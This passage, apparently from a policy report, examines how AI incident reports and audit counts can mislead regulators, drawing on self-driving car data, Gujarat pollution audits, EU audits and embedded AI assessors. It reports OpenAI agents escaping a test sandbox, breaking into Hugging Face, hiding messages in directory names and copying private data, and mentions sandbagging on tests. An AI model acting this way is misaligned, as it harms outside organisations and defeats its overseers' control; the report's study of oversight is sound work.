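| 19 July | A security alert leads OpenAI to investigate |
| 20 July | OpenAI connects the agents' activity to Hugging Face |
| 21 July | OpenAI discloses its involvement |

OpenAI's response time was one day measured from when it made the connection, two days from the alert, ten days from when the agents first ran commands on Hugging Face's servers, and about eight weeks from the first sighting of agents breaking their restrictions. A regulator would want the one-day figure to assess the company's candour and the eight-week figure to assess whether it can control its models.

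*When an AI agent escapes the sandbox* (2026), by the law firm Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer, reports OpenAI's statement that it became aware of the problem only after Hugging Face's disclosure. This is consistent with the alert on 19 July, but part of the company had seen warning signs in May. OpenAI says the leaders who handled the outage on 5 July did not know about the message board or understand how significant it was. Under laws that count time from when "the developer" discovers an incident, the deadline depends on whether one team's knowledge counts as the company's. If it does not, a company with poor internal communication gets more time.

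A repair time means little unless somebody checks that the repair worked. OpenAI opened an incident on 5 July and had rebuilt the service by 8 July, a repair time of three days that would also have looked good as a statistic. But the agents were back on the internet the same day, and the break-in at Hugging Face followed.

Legal IT Insider's *The five-day gap* reports that Hugging Face logged more than 17,000 events connected with the intrusion and suspected a leading AI developer, but could not tell which model was responsible. Hugging Face reported the attack to law enforcement, according to its *Security incident disclosure* (2026). Under the Code of Practice, OpenAI's reporting period would start only when it became aware of its own model's involvement. If that was on 20 July, the five-day limit for reporting a cybersecurity breach would have expired on 25 July, two weeks after the agents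 got in.

### Was the break-in reportable?

Lawyers disagree about whether OpenAI had to report the break-in to anyone. Arnold and Llerena (2026), in *When Reporting an AI Security Incident Is Not Mandatory*, argue that state law arguably did not require it. California, New York and Illinois define a "critical safety incident" identically, with four categories. Three of them require actual harm, such as bodily injury, which the break-in did not cause. That leaves the category for models that deceive their developer, which has three conditions:

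- **Deceptive techniques against the developer.** The agents got round OpenAI's restrictions, but when Arnold and Llerena wrote in July, it was unclear whether they had tried to hide it. OpenAI's later account points both ways. The agents encoded messages in the names of directories, yet some wrote plainly in their reasoning that the attack was "arguably unauthorized".
- **No evaluation designed to elicit the behaviour.** OpenAI had designed its test to elicit hacking in a closed environment, and an attack on a real company was no part of the design. This condition is arguably met.
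- **Materially increased catastrophic risk.** Arnold and Llerena consider this the hardest condition to satisfy, because the financial harm was limited and the incident was a long way from mass injury or destruction.

Their main objection is that the laws require a company to work out whether a model was deceptive and whether risk has increased before it knows whether it must report, although reports exist largely to help find this out. They would require companies to report a wider range of events, with longer deadlines for many of them. If reporting quickly would interfere with containing an incident, the company could send a short notice first and a full account later. This makes sense, and it also means that a longer response time would sometimes be better.

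Whether the incident was reportable under EU law is also disputed. Küsters argues in *The OpenAI-Hugging Face Incident* that the break-in probably falls outside the AI Act's reporting duty. Article 2(8) excludes research, testing and development before a model reaches the market, and Article 55 applies to models already on the market. The model mainly responsible was an internal one that OpenAI had never released. Bastians and Herbosch (2026) conclude in *The EU AI Act Mandates AI Incident Reporting* that the incident was reportable, but that future ones may not be.

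Küsters's argument is strong for the unreleased model, but OpenAI says agents running on GPT-5.6 Sol were also involved. They reproduced one of the exploits and copied private evaluation data from Hugging Face into a public dataset. If GPT-5.6 Sol was on the EU market by then, the market condition may not exclude its part in the break-in. It would still be unclear whether the harm was serious enough.

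OpenAI told the AI Office about the incident anyway, so it would appear in a count of reports received but might not appear in a count of incidents that the law required companies to report.

The same problem arose with a German wiki that OpenAI's agents had filled with their own messages. In September 2026 the Commission confirmed that OpenAI had filed a serious incident report about it, but did not disclose the legal basis or the filing date, so outsiders can't calculate how long OpenAI took to report. Hennis (2026) points out in *OpenAI Filed A Serious Incident Report It May Not Have Owed* that nobody died, no critical infrastructure failed and filling a dormant wiki with messages falls far short of serious harm to property. The Next Web's *OpenAI has filed an EU incident report on the hijacked German wiki* adds that unintended behaviour without a concrete consequence has no obvious reporting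 deadline.

The Code of Practice encourages companies to report doubtful cases by stating that a report is not an admission of wrongdoing. If OpenAI reports such cases and a competitor does not, OpenAI will have the higher count. Hennis notes that the Code also asks companies to consider "near misses" when they reassess their safety frameworks and identify risks. Near misses should be more common than serious incidents and so more useful for spotting trends, but the Code's deadlines apply only to serious incidents.

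### What counts as one incident?

Even with full disclosure, two people can count the same events differently. The visa applications could be one incident because they share a cause, two because they happened in May and August, or 20 because the model submitted 20 forms. Anthropic grouped six test runs into three incidents in July. The intrusion at Hugging Face produced more than 17,000 logged events but is a single entry in the public AI Incident Database. Any of these choices is acceptable, but it would be wrong to add together figures from companies that counted differently.

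Regulators of self-driving cars have dealt with such problems for years. *When Compliance Data Masquerades as Evaluation* (Lin, Guo et al., 2026) examines three kinds of driving data, which differ mainly in how well they account for exposure.

California required companies that tested self-driving cars on public roads to report their mileage and their "disengagements", the occasions when the automated system gave up control or the test driver took over. Dividing disengagements by miles gives a rate for each company, but the state's Department of Motor Vehicles says the reports were not meant for ranking companies. The same software might have one disengagement every 20,000 miles on quiet suburban roads and one every 5,000 miles in a crowded city centre. A cautious test driver also takes over more often. The reports left out testing in other states, on private roads and in simulation. California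 has since changed its reporting rules, so figures from before and after the change measure different things.

The US National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA) has ordered manufacturers and operators to report certain crashes involving automated driving or driver assistance. Crashes are closer than disengagements to what the public cares about, but the reports do not include the mileage needed to calculate a crash rate. If one company has 50 crashes in 10 million miles and another has 20 in 2 million, the second has fewer crashes but twice the crash rate (10 per million miles against 5).

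The federal count can also be too high or too low. A car's manufacturer and its fleet operator, for example, may both report the same crash, so adding up the reports counts it more than once. Companies also differ in how much they learn about crashes. If one company's cars send it data after every collision and another relies on customer complaints, the first will report more crashes even if the cars are equally safe. Early reports may be incomplete or unverified.

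Some reports arrive late. In August 2025 NHTSA opened an audit of Tesla after finding that the company had reported crashes several months or more after they happened. The order required most of these crashes to be reported within one or five days of Tesla learning of them. Tesla blamed a fault in its data collection, which it said it had fixed. Anyone who compared Tesla with its competitors before the late reports arrived would have used a count for Tesla that was too low.

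Waymo, which runs a driverless taxi service, has published crash comparisons that account for mileage, which addresses the main weakness of a raw count. Lin and colleagues discuss one by Kusano and colleagues, which compared crashes over 7.14 million driverless miles with estimates of how often human drivers crash. The comparison still depends on choosing human drivers who faced similar roads, places and conditions, since a taxi that stays within a few cities doesn't face the same hazards as the average American driver. Waymo was also closely involved in the analysis, which relied on the company's own mileage records. An independent researcher could not have done it with only the public crash reports.

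### Matching the data to the claim

Lin and colleagues argue that problems arise when people use data collected for monitoring to make comparisons it cannot support. They identify four kinds of mismatch and propose an "evaluation contract", a written statement of what must be true before the data can support a particular claim.

| Mismatch | What goes wrong | What the contract should specify |
|---|---|---|
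| Construct | The recorded event does not represent the quality in the claim, as when people treat few disengagements as proof of safety | The quality of interest, and why the event is a good measure of it |
| Exposure | People compare counts without knowing how many opportunities there were for an incident | The denominator, such as miles driven or tasks run |
| Domain | People apply results from one setting to another | The users, places and conditions that the claim covers |
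| Capture and governance | Companies record different events, and the company with the best data has an interest in the result | How the company finds and classifies events, who can see the data, who chose the comparison and how independent the evaluators are |

Someone might claim that one developer's agents are safer than another's because it reported three break-ins to outside systems this year and its competitor reported nine. Under the contract, the developers would first have to agree on what a break-in is and why break-ins are a good measure of safety. They would then have to disclose how many tasks their agents ran with internet access, and whether these were tests with reduced safeguards or ordinary work for customers. OpenAI's and Anthropic's break-ins happened in cybersecurity tests without the usual safeguards, so they are weak evidence of how often the released products break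 into outside systems. Finally, each developer would have to describe how it searched its logs, because a search like Anthropic's first scan will find fewer incidents than one like its later scan.

A company has to plan what to record about exposure and failures before it deploys a system, since it may be impossible to recover that information later. Anthropic could find January's incident in August because it still had the transcripts. If it had deleted them after three months, its incident count would have been too low, and it couldn't have known.

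The contract would stop many bad comparisons, but it does not supply the missing data. Lin and colleagues present it as a concept and have not tested it on a real regulator's figures. They also accept that extending it from driving to other kinds of AI needs more research. Much of the exposure data is commercially sensitive, and developers may choose to make no comparison rather than reveal how heavily customers use each product.

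### What zero incidents can show

For the gravest harms, the count will usually be zero. A zero does tell us something, and it is possible to calculate how much. If an incident has probability *p* in each of *n* independent trials, the probability of seeing none at all is (1 − *p*)ⁿ. The conventional upper limit for *p* is the value at which a run of *n* trials with no incident would happen only 5 percent of the time:

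*(1 − p)ⁿ = 0.05*

Taking natural logarithms of both sides gives *n* × ln(1 − *p*) = ln 0.05, which is about −3. When *p* is small, ln(1 − *p*) is close to −*p*, so

*p ≈ 3 ÷ n*

If an agent completes 1,000 tasks without a serious incident, its true incident rate could still be as high as 0.3 percent. This estimate comes from the rule of three, which divides 3 by the number of incident-free tasks. At that rate, a million tasks a day would lead to 3,000 serious incidents. The true rate may be far lower, or zero, but 1,000 tasks are too few to show it.

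Measuring how often a rare harm occurs takes a very large sample. The United States has a little over one road death per 100 million miles driven. An operator of self-driving cars would need about 300 million miles without a death to show that its cars' death rate is no higher than one per 100 million miles. Lin and colleagues cite earlier research that also implies it takes hundreds of millions of miles to prove a difference in severe outcomes.

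Frontier developers have much less relevant experience. If ten developers each go a year without a catastrophe, that is ten trials. The exact formula then gives an upper limit of 26 percent on the chance of a catastrophe per developer per year (the shortcut gives 30 percent, because it is rough when *n* is small). Nobody thinks a limit of 26 percent shows that the risk from today's models is acceptable, so regulators have to rely on other evidence, such as tests of what the models can do.

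The rule also assumes that the company notices every incident. If it finds only 40 percent of them, as Firm A does, the limit rises to 3 ÷ (0.4*n*), or 7.5 ÷ *n*, which is 0.75 percent for the 1,000 tasks.

The assumption that trials are independent is hard to satisfy with AI agents. In the Hugging Face break-in, agents that OpenAI meant to keep apart shared exploits on a message board, so one agent's discovery made success more likely for the rest. A thousand runs without an incident before such a discovery are weak evidence about the next thousand. Earlier trials are also weak evidence after a company updates a model, because they tested a different system.

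### What public databases can show

Regulators keep many incident reports confidential, so researchers often turn to public databases. The AI Incident Database groups published reports by incident, which avoids the duplication in the federal crash data. For example, entry 1604, on the Hugging Face break-in, links 12 reports. The OECD, an intergovernmental organisation of mostly wealthy countries, runs a monitor that automatically collects and classifies AI incidents from news sources.

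These databases are useful for learning that a kind of failure has happened at least once, and how it happened. A developer planning to give its agents internet access can read about the Hugging Face case and check whether its own test environment has the same weaknesses. A regulator can also use the entries to find incidents that its own definitions miss. For example, a database can include the false police tip, which SB 53 probably does not cover.

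Incident counts are a poor measure of rates and trends. An incident enters a news-based database only after someone discovers it, discloses it and writes about it. The false police tip happened in July but could not have appeared before October, so a count of July's incidents made in August would have omitted it. If journalists write more about AI next year, the count may rise without any change in the technology. The databases also lack a denominator, such as the number of times each product was used, so a popular product will tend to collect more entries than an obscure one that fails more often.

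Totals by company need particular care. The database's entry for the break-in lists OpenAI as both a developer of the system and a harmed party, because the agents also broke into OpenAI's own infrastructure. A simple count of harmed organisations would therefore include OpenAI as a victim alongside Hugging Face.

A regulator can make better use of these databases by comparing them with its confidential files. A reportable incident that is in the news but not in the files suggests that a company failed to report it, and the overlap between the databases and the files can help the regulator estimate how many incidents are in neither. Outsiders can't make this comparison in California, where individual incident reports are confidential.

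In *Indicator Serious Incident Reporting Government Notifications* (2025), the Future of Life Institute, a non-profit that grades AI companies on safety, assesses whether companies have arrangements for reporting serious incidents and telling governments about them. In November 2025 it found no information about an incident-reporting framework at OpenAI. In July 2026 OpenAI disclosed the Hugging Face break-in the day after connecting it to its own models, although its staff had seen the first warning signs in May.

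## What does the number of audits show?

Audits are easier to count than incidents, because a company knows when it has been audited. But the count is a poor measure of how well the auditors worked. In an experiment in India, two groups of factories filed almost the same number of pollution audits, 327 and 330, yet auditors in one group were about 80 percent less likely to report falsely that pollution was within the legal limit.

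AI adds a more basic difficulty, because people use the word "audit" for at least four different activities.

| Activity | Question it answers | Example | What a good result leaves open |
|---|---|---|---|
| Check of documents | Does the company's written argument hold up? | An outsider reviews a developer's risk report | Whether the company does what the documents describe |
| Test of a model | What can this model do, and how does it behave? | Outsiders test a model before its release | Whether later versions, or uses inside the company, are safe |
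| Review of conduct | Did the company follow its own safety framework? | An auditor checks whether staff ran the tests the framework promised | Whether the framework is strict enough |
| Certification of a management system | Does the company have the required processes? | A certifier awards an ISO/IEC 42001 certificate | Whether the company's models are dangerous |

OpenAI alone has used outsiders in several ways, according to its *Strengthening our safety ecosystem with external testing* (2025). Outside organisations tested early versions of GPT-5 with their own methods, and some could read the model's reasoning or try versions with fewer safeguards. For gpt-oss, whose weights anyone can download, OpenAI instead asked outsiders to review its own experiments on how dangerous a malicious user could make the models, because few organisations could have repeated the work. It also had experts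 try out biological scenarios and rate how much help the models gave. A survey by the Future of Life Institute (2025) asked companies whether they had commissioned external tests before release and which organisations had done them. The first question was yes or no, so a company that had commissioned one shallow test could truthfully answer yes.

Even one organisation's work on one company is hard to count. In May 2026 METR (2026), a nonprofit that evaluates advanced AI models, published a review of one section of Anthropic's February risk report, along with a version updated for changes it expected Anthropic to make. METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* covered Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI together. METR reviewed another section of an Anthropic risk report in October and published an assessment from inside the company in November. Anthropic could count these as five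 audits, or as four if the updated review belongs with the original. Across the industry, the four-company report could count as one audit or four.

The May review covered one argument, about the risk of catastrophe if Claude Opus 4.6 or a weaker Anthropic model automated AI research. METR's *Updated Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section* lists some of the evidence, including five passages that Anthropic had removed from the public report, a draft of an internal review, and answers to more than two dozen questions. All of these came from Anthropic, so the review depended partly on the company's candour. A count of audits gives this review the same weight as one that had less evidence, or one after which the company changed nothing.

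### The pollution auditors of Gujarat

Since 1996, the Indian state of Gujarat has required plants with a high potential for pollution to have a yearly environmental audit. The plants choose and pay their auditors, who visit three times a year, measure air and water pollution, and send their findings to the state regulator. An audit team can take on at most 15 plants a year, an audit firm can stay with a plant for at most three years in a row, and the regulator can strike off auditors who file inaccurate reports.

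Regulators, auditors and plants all told Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues that the audit system produced unreliable information (*Truth-telling by Third-party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms*, 2013). Plants that reported a price had paid about 24,000 rupees for an audit on average, but a proper audit of a textile plant, the most common kind, cost about 40,000. This suggests that many auditors did not take all the readings.

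Working with the regulator, the researchers divided 473 plants into two groups at random. The 240 control plants continued to hire their own auditors. For the other 233, the researchers changed the system in four ways:

- They assigned each plant an auditor at random, so it could not shop for a lenient one.
- They paid auditors a fixed fee from a central fund, averaging 45,000 rupees, which was enough to cover the work.
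- They sent engineers from independent colleges to repeat a random 20 percent of the readings. The auditors knew this could happen but not when.
- In the second year they paid for accuracy. The most accurate half of the auditors earned 52,500 rupees per audit and the least accurate quarter earned 35,000.

Near the end, the engineers also re-checked a sample of control plants. About six months after the last audits, the researchers measured pollution at plants in both groups.

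| | Plants that hired their own auditors | Plants in the reformed system |
|---|---|---|
| Audit reports filed in two years | 330 | 327 |
| Auditors' readings within the legal limit | 83% | 68% |
| How far auditors overstated compliance, judged by the re-checks | 29 percentage points | 5 percentage points |
| Readings within the limit in the final survey | 57% | 60% |

The false reports were most obvious for airborne particles. Auditors at the control plants reported that 7 percent of them exceeded the limit, while the engineers found that 59 percent did. Almost three-quarters of the auditors' readings were between 75 and 100 percent of the limit, compared with 19 percent of the engineers'. Many auditors had evidently made up figures that were low enough to pass but not low enough to attract attention. The reform made this less common, but 39 percent of auditors' readings at the reformed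 plants were still in that range, compared with 14 percent in the re-checks.

Some audit firms worked in both groups at once, and they reported higher pollution where the new rules applied. The improvement therefore came from the incentives and not simply from better auditors.

Pollution at the reformed plants also fell, by an average of 0.21 standard deviations (a measure of how widely readings vary). Most of the reduction was in water pollution and came from the dirtiest plants. The regulator rarely shut down plants that were slightly over the limit, but it threatened closure or cut off utilities in more than 70 percent of cases where pollution exceeded ten times the limit, so the worst polluters faced the greatest risk from an honest audit. A plant that cut its emissions from twelve times the limit to six would still have been over the limit. This helps explain why true compliance rose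 by only 2.7 percentage points, a difference that could be due to chance.

None of the usual indicators would have shown this success. The number of audits was the same in both groups, the true compliance rate barely differed, and the compliance rate that auditors reported was 15 points lower at the plants that had become cleaner.

The size of the reduction is less certain than its direction. A few control plants with extreme readings account for part of the reduction, and capping those readings lowers the estimate to between 0.11 and 0.14 standard deviations. The researchers introduced the changes as a package, so they could not isolate the effect of each one. But the pollution that auditors reported jumped when the bonus for accuracy began, which suggests that the bonus helped. The experiment lasted only two years, and Duflo and colleagues warn that the engineers might eventually have started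 colluding with the auditors.

### Would the same reform work for AI?

AI assessors have a similar conflict of interest, because developers choose them and often pay them. In 2025 OpenAI offered to pay all its outside assessors, some of whom declined, and no payment depended on the results. This rules out buying a particular verdict, but an assessor that wants to be invited back still has a reason to be lenient. Developers could instead pay into a common fund, as long as someone else decided which assessors received the money.

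Random assignment would be harder for AI audits. Gujarat had 42 audit firms in the first year of the experiment, and about nine in ten of the plants were textile factories. Few organisations can assess a frontier model, and they specialise. One may be good at testing a model's knowledge of viruses and another at detecting deception, so random assignment could send the wrong experts. Duflo and colleagues suggest longer assignments where an auditor needs time to learn a client's business, which would suit audits of AI developers. There are also too few developers to repeat the experiment, because a trial with five companies in each group could miss even a large effect.

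The re-checks worked because the engineers measured the same pollutants with the same technology and compared the results with a numerical limit. Nobody has set a comparable limit for how often a model may deceive its users. Where a test is well defined, though, re-checking a model could be easier than re-checking a chimney, because a plant's smoke changes from day to day, while a company can store the exact version of a model and let a second team repeat the test. EconoTimes' *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools* (2026) reports that Irene Solaiman, Hugging Face's policy chief, said expertise and repeatable tests matter alongside access.

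Advance warning is a problem for both plant audits and AI tests. Gujarat's plants knew when the auditors were coming and could run their filters that day, so the engineers arrived unannounced. An AI model may recognise a test and deliberately underperform, which researchers call sandbagging. The equivalent of an unannounced visit would be a test that the model cannot distinguish from ordinary use, or a search of records of its ordinary use.

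Honest audits also need consequences. The dirtiest plants cleaned up because a regulator was ready to cut off their electricity. Apollo Research, a research organisation that tests whether AI models deceive their developers, gives a similar warning in *Principles for Embedded Evaluations* (2026), which says that evaluations "may not amount to much" if companies give the findings little weight in their decisions.

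### Three verdicts under the Digital Services Act

The Digital Services Act, the EU's law on online platforms, already requires yearly independent audits. *Addressing the regulatory gap* (2024) explains that the requirement applies to very large platforms and search engines, and that the audit firm must describe what it audited and how. The auditor must give an opinion of "positive", "positive with comments" or "negative", according to the text of Article 37 in *Auditing Recommender Systems* (2023). Unless the opinion is "positive", the report must recommend specific measures and a timeframe for carrying them out. These reports provide much more information than a count of audits, and the following year's auditor can follow up on them.

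Comparing the opinions is still difficult. *Beyond the Checkbox* (2026) examined four reports from the first round, including audits of Facebook and Instagram by EY and of TikTok by KPMG. The reports covered the same law and the same period, August 2023 to June 2024. But if KPMG judged TikTok more favourably on some duty than EY judged Facebook, TikTok might have complied better or KPMG might have been more lenient. To find out which, both firms would have to audit the same platform, or a third party would have to re-check both firms' audits, as the engineers did in Gujarat.

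Sampling, the subject of *Doing Audits Right?* (2025), can also affect an audit's verdict. If a platform handles 1 percent of users' complaints unlawfully, an auditor who examines 50 complaints at random has about a 40 percent chance of finding at least one violation (1 − 0.99⁵⁰), while one who examines 500 has a 99 percent chance. A platform that chooses its own auditor may prefer the less thorough one, who is more likely to report a clean result.

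The number of reports partly depends on how the law divides companies into services. *Doing Audits Right?* cites separate first-round reports on Google's Maps, Play, Search, Shopping and YouTube, so one company accounts for at least five audits.

### Grading how much an audit can prove

Audits would be easier to compare if each were graded by how much confidence it justifies. In *Frontier AI Auditing*, Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues (2026) propose four such grades, called "AI Assurance Levels". At the lowest, AAL-1, auditors rely heavily on what the company tells them and mainly assess a particular system. The paper describes AAL-1 as the peak of current practice and recommends it as a baseline for frontier AI.

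At AAL-2, auditors see more confidential information, rely less on the company's statements and examine risks across the whole company. Brundage and colleagues recommend AAL-2 as a near-term goal for the most advanced developers. AAL-3 and AAL-4 are not yet feasible. An AAL-4 audit would let auditors rule out that the company had deceived them about anything important.

More audits do not necessarily provide more assurance, because auditors at different levels can have different access. If a company withholds the same log from ten AAL-1 auditors, all ten will miss what is in it, and their agreement will be less reassuring than it looks. One AAL-2 auditor with access to the log could learn more than all ten.

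A level describes how thorough an audit was, not what it found. A company might pass an AAL-1 audit and fail an AAL-2 audit of the same practices, so a regulator that rewarded good results without considering the level would encourage shallow audits. Someone also has to decide which level an audit reached, and auditors have a reason to be generous when they grade their own work. The paper recommends a body to oversee auditors, with the power to revoke their accreditation, and standard contract terms to stop companies from shopping for a favourable auditor. Some of its co-authors work for METR, Apollo Research and other organisations that assess AI companies, so they have experience of auditing and stand to benefit from more of it.

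Brundage and colleagues also want audit findings to expire when their assumptions no longer hold, because an accurate conclusion can become misleading within days or weeks. If a developer completed twelve audits in a year and has since replaced the models examined in seven of them, only the other five may be of much use in judging its current products.

### Assessors inside the companies

In autumn 2026, Anthropic and OpenAI began letting outside assessors work inside their offices. Apollo Research had argued for this in *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026). Outsiders had often tested only the final version of a model, shortly before its release. Apollo wrote that such tests could not have caught the Hugging Face break-in, because the problem arose much earlier in development. Apollo hoped to become an embedded assessor itself, but its argument is sound,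 because the main model involved in the break-in was unreleased.

Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) announced in October that a METR team had begun to receive "employee-like access". Boero (2026), in *Six évaluateurs indépendants s'installent chez Anthropic*, reports that the team has six members and that Anthropic cannot veto their conclusions. Anthropic can, however, require them to redact some sensitive information.

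METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) examined how far AI was speeding up the company's own research. METR could freely publish its main conclusions about risk, but Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR had found most informative. Anthropic said rival developers could use the confidential details to speed up their own work. That is a legitimate concern, since publishing a faster way to build AI could increase the danger.

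METR had the right to disclose that Anthropic had made redactions and whether METR's findings depended on them, and it published a table of the important evidence it could and could not discuss. Readers therefore know roughly what is missing, but they cannot check METR's reasoning. Much of the hidden evidence had several plausible interpretations, so another expert might have read it differently. In its earlier report on four companies, however, METR stated that, except where noted, no further redacted information was important to its conclusions. Each report would count as one audit despite this difference.

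OpenAI followed in November. Its *Our first phase of embedded assessments* names four assessors: Apollo Research, METR, Transluce and Goodfire. The terms quoted by Mowshowitz (2026) in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators* show that their tasks differ considerably. METR will look for misbehaviour in OpenAI's largest run of reinforcement learning, a form of training that rewards a model for good results, and will set its own priorities within the agreed access. Goodfire will study models' internal workings, mainly to help OpenAI's researchers make safety improvements. Mowshowitz thinks Goodfire's role looks like contract work. That work may be very useful, but anyone who reports that OpenAI has "four independent auditors" should mention the difference.

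Apollo Research's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026) describes a team of six that will spend four months investigating whether models try to subvert their developers' controls. OpenAI can ask Apollo to remove confidential information, including evidence for Apollo's conclusions, but it cannot ask for a removal simply because a finding is unfavourable. Apollo cannot publish what employees tell it unless OpenAI formally confirms the information or Apollo establishes it independently. If OpenAI declines to confirm something, Apollo can say so.

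In September, OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, had promised assessors the kind of access employees have. In NPR's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026), researchers said the programme fell far short of this. Sydney Von Arx, founder of the research group Nightingale, said that only two of the assessors seemed able to talk to employees and that none could read OpenAI's internal Slack messages. OpenAI replied that no standards for embedded assessments exist yet, that it expects to deepen its relationships with the assessors, and that they can ask to speak to employees it has not approved in advance.

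The new terms still give assessors more freedom to publish than some earlier contracts did. Under the contract excerpts that OpenAI released in 2025, assessors needed its written approval before publishing anything from their work. Transluce, a nonprofit research lab, now has editorial control over its report, subject to redactions. The 2025 contracts treated the outputs of unreleased models as confidential, and Transluce similarly may not publish results about models that OpenAI uses only internally. The public will therefore learn least about the kind of model that broke into Hugging Face, although the OpenAI Foundation board's safety committee will receive the full findings.

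According to Constantin's *OpenAI sets out what safety assessors should test* (2026), OpenAI also wants time to fix problems before assessors publish them. A delay makes sense for a security hole that attackers could use, but a yearly count of published findings may then omit the most recent ones.

### What to publish alongside the count

A company or regulator that publishes the number of audits conducted should attach a short record of each one. This is feasible because Transluce's *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI* gives most of the facts such a record needs, even before the work has produced any results.

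| Fact | Transluce's pilot at OpenAI |
|---|---|
| Question | How well OpenAI's internal tests capture behaviour such as deception, manipulation and reward hacking (exploiting flaws in how a task is scored) |
| Dates | Six weeks from early December 2026 |
| Access | A handful of models, including at least one internal one; selected tests; transcripts of past runs; safety documents. Transluce will report which requests OpenAI declined |
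| Independence | Transluce takes no payment. OpenAI covers computing costs and approves the staff |
| Standard | AEF-1, a standard for evaluators' working conditions, which does not set a pass mark for models |
| Limits on publication | OpenAI can request redactions, and results about internal-only models stay private |
| Findings | To follow after the pilot |
| Repairs | To follow; a fuller assessment planned for early 2027 could check them |

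The entry on repairs needs the most care. If an auditor finds eight faults and the company says it has fixed them all, the record should show how many of those repairs someone outside the company has tested. OpenAI rebuilt a service in July and agents escaped from it the same day, which is a good reason not to rely on a company's word.

Readers can't tell whether twelve audits is a lot unless they know how many companies or models should have been audited. They also need to know how many audits companies commissioned but did not publish. An AI developer could keep an unwelcome assessment private, as some New York employers did with their bias audits, unless its contract lets the auditor disclose that the audit took place.

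## What happens when an indicator becomes a target?

A company that publishes only its favourable audits improves its record without making its AI safer. This is a form of gaming, which means improving an indicator without improving what it is meant to measure. Gaming is more tempting when the indicator is a target, because fines, jobs and reputations then depend on the number.

Two laws from the 1970s describe the problem. The economist Charles Goodhart saw central banks target the money supply to control inflation, and then saw the link between the two break down. As Goodhart (2006) words it, a statistical pattern "will tend to collapse once pressure is placed upon it for control purposes". According to *Goodhart's law* (2018), a first-person account on a central-banking blog, the law began as an offhand remark at a conference in Sydney in 1975. Most people know it from the anthropologist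 Marilyn Strathern's later version: "When a measure becomes a target, it ceases to be a good measure".

Campbell's law, named after the psychologist Donald Campbell, goes further. It holds that the more people use a number to make social decisions, the more pressure there is to corrupt it and the more it distorts the activity it monitors. One of Campbell's examples was American police departments that came under pressure to solve a larger share of crimes. Some put off recording complaints until they had solved the crimes, which corrupted the statistic. Burglars could also get lighter sentences by confessing to other unsolved burglaries, probably including some they hadn't committed, and this damaged the justice system.

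If a regulator rewards AI companies for having many audits, the number of audits may stop being a sign of careful oversight (Goodhart's law), and the audits themselves may get worse (Campbell's law).

### Five ways to game a compliance figure

| Type of gaming | Indicator | How the figure improves | What goes wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| Selecting easy cases | Share of systems audited | The company has its simplest systems audited first | The riskiest systems wait longest |
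| Moving effort away from what is unmeasured | Time taken to respond to incidents | Engineers stop working on prevention and answer incident reports | More incidents happen |
| Reclassifying events | Number of serious incidents | Reviewers record borderline cases as near misses | The harm is the same |
| Bunching at a threshold | Share of incidents reported within 15 days | Staff hurry the reports that are nearly late and let the others wait until day 14 | Urgent reports arrive later than they could |
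| Looking less hard for problems | Number of incidents | The company searches fewer logs | Incidents go unnoticed |

It is hard to spot when a company has selected easy cases, because every fact behind its figure is true. A company with eight simple chatbots and two agents that can move customers' money could have outsiders audit only the chatbots and report that 80 percent of its systems have been externally audited. The EU's discarded KPI on state-of-the-art evaluations had the same weakness, because a provider could raise its score by leaving exploratory tests out of its report.

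A company may search less thoroughly for incidents without deciding to. If it never gets round to checking its old logs, it will look better on both incident counts and response times, like the firm in the earlier example that missed most of its incidents.

Bevan and Hood (2006), in *What's Measured Is What Matters*, describe another problem, the "ratchet effect", which was common in Soviet industry. Planners based next year's target on this year's output, so a factory manager who far exceeded one target would face a much harder one. Managers learned to exceed their targets only slightly. An AI developer that could report every incident within two days might likewise take ten if it expected regulators to shorten the legal deadline after seeing companies meet it easily.

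### Ambulances and the eight-minute target

Bevan and Hood mainly study the National Health Service (NHS) in England. From 2001 the government published a star rating for each NHS organisation, which condensed about 50 kinds of targets into a single score. Managers whose organisations did badly risked losing their jobs.

One target required ambulances to reach 75 percent of life-threatening emergencies within eight minutes. It had existed since 1996, but in 1999–2000 some ambulance services reached only 40 percent. In 2002–03 it became a key target in the star ratings, and by the end of that year even the worst service reported nearly 70 percent.

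Some of this improvement was not real. If staff record response times honestly, the number of calls should decline fairly smoothly with each additional minute. In some services it jumped at eight minutes, which strongly suggests that staff had recorded slightly longer times as eight minutes or less. Health inspectors found evidence that a third of ambulance services had "corrected" their times in this way.

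Changing a small share of records can be enough to meet a target. Suppose an ambulance service is supposed to reach 75 percent of life-threatening calls within eight minutes. It receives 1,000 such calls, reaches 700 within eight minutes and reaches another 80 between eight and nine minutes. If staff change the records for 50 of those 80 to show eight minutes or less, the recorded rate rises from 70 to 75 percent, although no patient received help any sooner.

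Ambulance services also varied in the share of emergency calls they classed as life-threatening, from under 10 percent to over 50 percent, and the rules were unclear about when the clock started. There were strong allegations that some services had moved ambulance depots from the countryside to towns, where they could reach more people within eight minutes. Rural patients would then have waited longer.

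Deadlines for reporting AI incidents have similar weaknesses, because the developer usually decides what counts as an incident and when it "discovered" the event. A company that reports five days late can appear on time by claiming a later discovery date, and an outsider without access to its internal messages would have trouble proving it.

The worst harm that Bevan and Hood report came from neglecting work that was not measured. A major hospital met its target for new eye appointments by cancelling and delaying follow-up appointments, which had no target. As a result, at least 25 patients lost their vision over two years.

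Hospitals also had a target for emergency patients to wait no more than four hours. Some kept patients in ambulances outside until staff were confident of meeting the target. In 2002–03, official figures showed that 139 of 158 hospital trusts saw 90 percent of patients in time, but only 69 percent of patients in an independent survey reported waits that short. By 2004–05, the official figure was 96 percent and the survey figure was 77 percent. If patients' memories were roughly accurate, the official figures were too high in both years, but waits had still improved.

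Nobody systematically audited the figures, many of which came from the organisations that the government was rating. Bevan and Hood therefore could not tell how much of the reported improvement was real. They suspected that the government preferred not to check, because it was as keen as the managers for the targets to succeed. An AI regulator that has promised to raise compliance would have the same reason to accept favourable figures without checking them.

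### Did the targets work anyway?

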